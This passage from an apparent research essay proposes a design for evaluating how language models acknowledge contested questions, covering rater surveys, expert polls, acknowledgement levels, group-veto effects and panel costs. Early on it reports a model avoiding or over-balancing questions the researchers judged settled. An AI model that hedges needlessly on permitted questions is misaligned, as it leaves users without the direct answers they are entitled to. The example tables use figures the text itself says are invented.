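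Fisher and colleagues discuss a related reply, that neutrality of justification requires only that political principles not rest on the claim that one way of life is better than another. They accept that this kind of neutrality may be possible for people who admit that it depends on values such as tolerance. The disagreement is then partly about wording, since both sides accept that neutrality depends on some values.

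Their own experiment required a choice of values before testing began. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on several kinds of question, and first had to decide which type of response each kind of question should get. For 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its responses and avoided the question in another 16.7%, which they considered too cautious.

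A balanced answer about whether slavery is wrong can fairly be called too cautious. But the Declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, and people who respect human rights disagree about whether that is a universal right or a good policy for countries that can afford it. Fisher and colleagues treated the whole document as settled, so they counted a balanced answer about holidays as the same mistake as a balanced answer about slavery. They describe their choices as subjective and state them openly, so a reader who disagrees about holidays can see which scores to discount.

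## How could a better evaluation be built?

Anyone who builds a test of acknowledgement has to make choices like the one about paid holidays. A better design would keep these choices separate and publish each one, so that a reader who rejects one could still use the rest of the results. It could have seven steps:

1. State what "contested" means, and for which population.
2. Sample disputed questions, settled controls and questions whose status is itself disputed.
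3. Ask raters separately for their own answer, for their estimate of how others would answer, and whether the dispute is reasonable.
4. Ask experts what the evidence supports.
5. Have raters mark every level of acknowledgement they would accept.
6. Report the results by group.
7. Repeat the work with other panels and cutoffs, and refresh the labels as disputes change.

Researchers have already tried most of these steps individually, though none of the tests described so far includes them all.

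### Defining "contested" and choosing the questions

A useful definition of "contested" can be checked. For example, researchers could call a question contested if at least 15% of US adults gave each of two conflicting answers in a poll from the past three years. Annotators who disagree about a label could then consult the same poll, and a developer with mostly Indian users would know that the labels don't cover those users. Researchers who also care whether the opposing answers are reasonable should record that as a second label, because the two labels would differ on evolution.

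*DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, offers a precedent for balancing the questions. It has 20 claims in each of four categories: true, consensus opinion, genuinely contested ("The United States should abolish the Electoral College") and false ("The Earth is flat"). The researchers picked the claims from a larger pool generated by language models, then categorized them by hand. They had no category for claims that some people consider contested and others consider settled.

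Twenty questions of each kind would also be too few to measure error rates precisely. If a model wrongly hedged on 10% of settled controls, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points with 20 controls and 6 points with 100.

Questions whose status is disputed need their own category because false balance is most likely to mislead people about them. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed testing questions of value, factual questions with a high-consensus answer, and policy questions that mix the two. Stray and colleagues later left factual questions out of PARETO.

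Researchers could find such questions in a pilot study, by looking for cases where raters split over whether a dispute is reasonable, or polls show division but experts largely agree. They should settle the categories before testing any model. Otherwise they could be tempted to reclassify a question because a model they expected to do well failed it.

### What to ask the raters

A better evaluation would ask raters separate questions about their own answer, their estimate of public opinion and what they consider reasonable, because the three can differ. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) introduced a similar separation for offensive language. Raters said whether a comment offended them, then predicted how people with other political affiliations would judge it.

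Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed the resulting labels for 2,338 YouTube comments on US cable news videos to see whether one group could stand in for another. If so, researchers could recruit fewer people from hard-to-reach groups. Independents predicted each party's judgements better than the other party did, but they were still a poor substitute for Republicans. Chance-corrected agreement between the Independents' majority predictions and the Republicans' majority votes was only 0.354, where 1 is perfect agreement.

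Asking annotators for both their own answers and estimates of how others would answer also lets researchers check the estimates against the answers. In the survey data behind *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026), 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax, but the average estimate was 37%. This mistake would barely affect a label of "contested", because the public looks divided at either figure. It would matter much more for grading, because a rater who made it might approve a response that said most Americans oppose the tax.

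Researchers should still expect some noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) advises training raters thoroughly and checking whether clearer instructions would resolve a disagreement before treating it as a difference of opinion. The order of the questions could also matter, since people who have just given their own answer may be more likely to project it onto others. Asking half the raters to estimate others' views first would show whether the order has an effect.

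### A separate judgement of the evidence

Most raters can say what they would accept but not what the evidence supports. To find out what it supports, researchers need to survey enough experts. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues developed a quick way to do this in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024). They emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, usually through a colleague at the same institution, and asked how far they agreed that science had put the viral cause of COVID-19 "beyond reasonable doubt". The survey took about ten seconds, and 6,807 scientists (34%) replied within a month. Comparable surveys had response rates of 7% to 25%.

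Only 93.2% agreed, even though the claim is about as settled as a scientific claim can be. Lack of expertise doesn't explain the shortfall, since physicists agreed at almost the same rate. Some scientists may hold that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, and one objected that although a virus triggers the disease, lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. Vickers and colleagues therefore suggest treating agreement of about 93% as the baseline for a solid consensus in surveys on other topics that use the same method and wording. Researchers who required 97% would label the cause of COVID-19 contested.

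The wording can matter more than the topic. At Argentina's national research council, only 78% agreed with the original statement, which used the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". About six months later, Vickers and colleagues asked scientists there whether "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, and over 99% agreed. Only 143 people answered the second survey, and opinion could have changed in the meantime, but the original phrase probably accounts for much of the difference.

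Whether a question counts as contested can also depend on how researchers treat neutral answers. *Could it be aliens?* (Vickers, 2026) describes a survey of astrobiologists conducted within days of NASA's 2025 announcement of possible signs of past life in a Martian rock. In the survey, 15.1% agreed that scientists had probably found extraterrestrial life, 44.6% disagreed and 40.3% were neutral. Suppose a question counts as contested among experts if at least 20% take the minority side. The Martian question would be settled if researchers counted everyone, but contested if they left out the neutral answers, because agreement would rise to 25%. Publishing all three percentages would be better than choosing one of these labels.

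Researchers could save money by following an official body instead, but they would have to name it, since such bodies can disagree. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that if the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, gave conflicting advice on vaccine safety, about 35% of people would be more likely to accept the AMA's recommendation and 16% the CDC's. An instruction to "follow the health authorities" would therefore leave annotators to choose which authority to follow.

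Expert surveys still measure opinion, and Vickers doesn't want polling to replace evidence. A short summary of the main studies beside each expert label would show readers what the opinion is based on. For questions of value, experts should assess only the factual parts, such as whether the death penalty deters murder.

### Marking every acceptable level

A yes-or-no grade for acknowledgement hides large differences between responses. In their study of disputed inventions, Guey and colleagues also graded responses on three levels. They found that 60.5% presented the credit as fully contested, 34.9% named a main inventor and at least one rival, and 4.6% named only one person. The acknowledgement rate is therefore 95.4% if naming a rival is enough and 60.5% if it isn't. Reporting all three figures lets readers choose which standard to apply.

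The same levels can describe what raters want. Suppose that 100 raters, 50 in each of two groups, read three responses to a question and mark every one they would accept:

- **Level 0** gives one answer and mentions no dispute.
- **Level 1** gives an answer and mentions the dispute.
- **Level 2** sets out the sides without ruling between them.

On climate change and the flat Earth, levels 0 and 1 give the answer that the evidence supports. Capital punishment has no such answer, so half of each group reads responses in favour of it and half reads responses against it. The table shows the percentage of groups A and B who would accept each level. All the figures are invented.

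| Question | Level 0 (A / B) | Level 1 (A / B) | Level 2 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is capital punishment ever justified? | 10 / 12 | 20 / 24 | 90 / 86 |
| Is human activity the main cause of recent climate change? | 80 / 20 | 60 / 50 | 14 / 86 |
| Is the Earth flat? | 96 / 94 | 30 / 34 | 4 / 6 |

A model's mean acceptance is the share of raters who would accept its level of response, averaged over the three questions. If a model always responds at level 2, 88% of raters would accept its response on capital punishment, 50% on climate change and 5% on the flat Earth, for a mean of about 48%. Researchers could instead count only the less satisfied group of raters on each question, which gives 86%, 14% and 4%, or a mean of about 35%.

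| Model's behaviour | Mean acceptance, all raters | Mean acceptance, less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|
| Always level 0 | 52% | 41% |
| Always level 1 | 36% | 33% |
| Always level 2 | 48% | 35% |
| Level 2 on capital punishment, 1 on climate change, 0 on the flat Earth | 79% | 77% |

Under both rules, the model that adapts to the question does far better than any model that doesn't. The other models' scores depend on the mix of questions. For example, adding another settled control question with the same results as the flat Earth question would raise the score for "always level 0" from 52% to 63% among all raters. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each type of question.

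### What 100 raters can show

On climate change, combining the two groups hides almost everything of interest. The margin of error for a share *p* of *n* raters, at the usual 95% level, is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

| Level | Group A | Group B | Gap between groups | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% ± 11 | 20% ± 11 | 60 points ± 16 | 50% ± 10 |
| 1 | 60% ± 14 | 50% ± 14 | 10 points ± 19 | 55% ± 10 |
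| 2 | 14% ± 10 | 86% ± 10 | 72 points ± 14 | 50% ± 10 |

The results for all raters can't show which level is most acceptable, because the 5-point difference between levels 0 and 1 is smaller than its margin of error. With these figures, that margin would be between 8 and 15 points, depending on how many people accept both levels, since the same people judge every level. The gaps between the groups at levels 0 and 2 are several times their margins, so they are clearly not due to chance. Level 1 is the only level at which the groups might agree, though half of group B would still reject it.

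The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so halving it takes four times as many raters. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) suggests running a small pilot study and using this relationship to decide how many human ratings to collect. Here, a 5-point margin for levels 0 and 1 would take about 280 to 900 raters, and a pilot would show which end of that range is more realistic.

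Three levels may also be too coarse. Cheon found that a scale from 0 to 3 missed changes in how assertively a model stated the scientific consensus. Two responses could both be at level 1 even if one gave the dispute half a sentence and the other gave it most of the text. Researchers should keep the full responses so others can grade them more finely later.

### When a small group has a veto

Scoring by the less satisfied group prevents a model from doing well by pleasing only the majority. Stray and colleagues tested a similar rule on PARETO and two others, based on the difference and the ratio between the two sides' approval. All three gave similar results, largely because the balanced responses were about equally popular with both sides. The choice of rule would matter more if groups were small or their approval very unequal.

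Suppose the panel also includes group C, five people who believe that the Earth is flat. None of them accepts level 0, one accepts level 1 and all five accept level 2. About 90% of the 105 raters still accept a plain answer, but the score for the least satisfied group is now 0% at level 0, 20% at level 1 and 4% at level 2. A developer would therefore get the best score by having the model mention a dispute about the shape of the Earth. If group C has no effect on the other two questions, these five people's answers to one question lower the adaptive model's score from 77% to 45%.

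A minimum group size would prevent this. Stray and colleagues discuss a rule from the theory of justified representation. The rule guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of positions a response has room for. With 105 raters and three positions, a group would need 35 members, so group C would not qualify, but with 21 positions a group would need only five. The rule makes the cutoff explicit, but someone still has to choose *k*.

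Small groups also lower this score by chance. If half of a large population would accept a response regardless of group, the lower result from two groups of 50 raters would average about 46%, and the lowest from five groups of 20 would average about 37%. Scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number and size of groups. Researchers could estimate how much of the shortfall is due to chance by randomly reassigning raters to groups and recalculating the score.

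A minimum group size doesn't help when a large group is wrong. Group B makes up half the panel, and 86% of its members would accept a response that treats the cause of climate change as open. Even unanimous acceptance would not be evidence that the cause is open, just as a 1960 poll would not have been evidence about whether smoking causes lung cancer.

### Combining acceptance with evidence

Stray and colleagues leave to future research whether seeking approval would also make responses more accurate. Until someone tests this, an evaluation that includes factual questions needs a way to take the evidence into account.

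One option is a weighted average. Suppose experts rate how well each level represents the evidence on climate change, and give level 0 a score of 100, level 1 a score of 80 and level 2 a score of 0. Researchers could combine these with acceptance by the less satisfied group, which was 20, 50 and 14:

combined score = *w* × acceptance + (1 − *w*) × evidence

With a weight *w* of 0.3 on acceptance, level 0 scores 76 and level 1 scores 71. The two tie at a weight of 0.4, and at 0.5 level 1 leads by 65 to 60. No measurement can establish the right weight, and readers who saw only the combined score could not tell how much the result depended on that choice.

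Another option is to have experts rule out any level that misrepresents the evidence before researchers compare acceptance of the rest. On climate change, this would exclude level 2 and leave level 1 ahead of level 0. This would stop a popular falsehood from winning, but it requires a yes-or-no judgement from experts, which would be difficult for a question like whether there is life on Mars. It also wouldn't remove group C's veto if experts thought that a brief mention of flat-Earth belief was accurate.

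Researchers could also leave questions unscored when their status is disputed. In the example, the adaptive model's score for the less satisfied group would rise from 77% to 90% without the climate question. But a model that called the cause of climate change an open question would also get 90% if it did as well on the other two questions. Developers would have no reason to fix that answer, and researchers could drop awkward questions by declaring their status disputed.

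The best default is to report acceptance and evidence side by side, and to give a single score only where they point to the same level:

| Question | Most accepted by group A | Most accepted by group B | What the evidence supports | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital punishment | Level 2 | Level 2 | No single answer | Score against level 2 |
| Climate change | Level 0 | Level 2 | Human activity is the main cause | Publish the results without a single score |
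| Flat Earth | Level 0 | Level 0 | The Earth is not flat | Score against level 0 |

For questions like the one on climate change, researchers would publish how often each model responds at each level, along with the groups' preferences and the experts' judgement. A developer of a science tutor could then aim for level 0, while a developer of a tool for policy analysts might prefer level 1. If a funder or regulator insists on a single figure, the filter is better than a weighted average because it is easier to explain and challenge.

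The levels describe only the form of a response, so "The Earth is flat, though many people disagree" is a level 1 response even though it is false. At every level, graders should therefore record separately whether the answer is correct, whether it describes the dispute accurately, and how much it acknowledges the dispute.

### Recruiting, paying and documenting the panel

PARETO gives an idea of the cost. Stray and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, aiming for 45% conservatives, 40% liberals and 15% moderates. They paid $2.25 for an estimated ten minutes' work. The liberal and moderate places filled within days, but the researchers had to raise the payment to $3.00 to attract enough conservatives. Payments to the 7,434 participants came to between about $17,000 and $22,000, before any platform fees. Each participant evaluated four responses,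 so each evaluation cost roughly 56 to 75 cents.

At that rate, a test in which 100 raters judged three levels of response to each of 300 questions would need 90,000 evaluations and cost about $50,000 to $68,000. It might cost less, since PARETO's participants also rated seven statements and wrote comments about each response. Most of this would be a one-off expense, because the raters judge levels of acknowledgement rather than particular models. Researchers could test a new model without another panel by grading the level of acknowledgement in its responses. An LLM judge could do that grading once researchers had checked its grades against people's. Stray's original proposal allowed 12 months for a comparable project, half of it for building the automated test.

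Clear instructions also save money. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a task with clearly defined options was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as three ratings per item on an ambiguous task. Quality checks can be fairly simple. Stray and colleagues removed 51 people after checking for implausibly fast answers, copied or irrelevant comments, and signs of AI-written text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends showing raters the material in random order and not telling them what result the researchers expect. It also names specialised platforms for recruiting doctors and lawyers, who could check the evidence on medical and legal questions.

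Quotas for political affiliation don't make a panel representative in other ways. PARETO's participants were mostly women and had an average age of 40. Readers can allow for this only if researchers publish it, and Xu and Jurgens cite a review that found few datasets with information about annotators' identities. For a test of acknowledgement, useful documentation would include:

- the dates, country, recruitment method and payment
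- the exact instructions, and the responses that illustrated each level
- each rater's own answers and labels, under an anonymous identifier
- how many people the researchers removed, and why

Detailed records can reveal who the raters are, especially in small groups. Vickers and colleagues left out any combination of institution and scientific field with fewer than ten people, because a unanimous vote would have shown how each person answered. A test that publishes raters' political opinions needs at least as much protection.

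### Other panels, other cutoffs and later years

Before relying on the labels, researchers should have a second panel rate a random sample of the questions and report how many labels change. They should also recalculate the results with different cutoffs and report any conclusion that a small change reverses. For example, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* assumes that a well-calibrated model hedges on at least 67% of contested topics, so a model fails its overconfidence test only if its rate of unhedged responses is significantly above 33%. A model that leaves 20 of 50 responses (40%) unhedged passes, because 40% is not significantly above 33%, but it would fail if the cutoff were 25%.

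Labels also go out of date. Public contention can change over decades, as Dori-Hacohen and colleagues found with the death penalty, and expert opinion can change faster. After researchers reported possible traces of life on the distant planet K2-18b in April 2025, 35.1% of the astrobiologists whom Vickers and colleagues surveyed strongly disagreed that anyone had probably found extraterrestrial life. After the announcement about Mars that September, only 11.1% did. The two claims rested on different evidence, so the drop doesn't show that people changed their minds about one claim. But a label for "Have scientists found signs of alien life?" would still have needed an update within five months.

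Frequent surveys are feasible. Vickers and colleagues expanded their network to about 50,000 scientists at 80 institutions, and only 0.3% of those invited to the first survey asked not to be contacted again. They think results after 72 hours could give a good estimate of the final figure. Early results may overstate agreement, though, because people who reply late tend to agree less. In the COVID-19 survey, agreement fell from 95.2% halfway through to 93.2% at the end.

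Researchers might review the labels for political questions every year and those for scientific questions every two or three years, with an earlier review after a major study, court ruling or election. They should keep the old labels, because otherwise they can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the labels. Suppose a model scores 80% in 2026 and its successor scores 75% on the refreshed labels in 2027. If the older model's saved responses would score only 72% on the new labels, the successor has improved by 3 points, even though its reported score is lower.

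Refreshed labels can also unfairly penalize a model without web search for missing a dispute that began after its training ended. Researchers could report results on questions about such disputes separately. The omission would still matter to users, but the remedy would be to give the model newer information rather than train it to hedge more.
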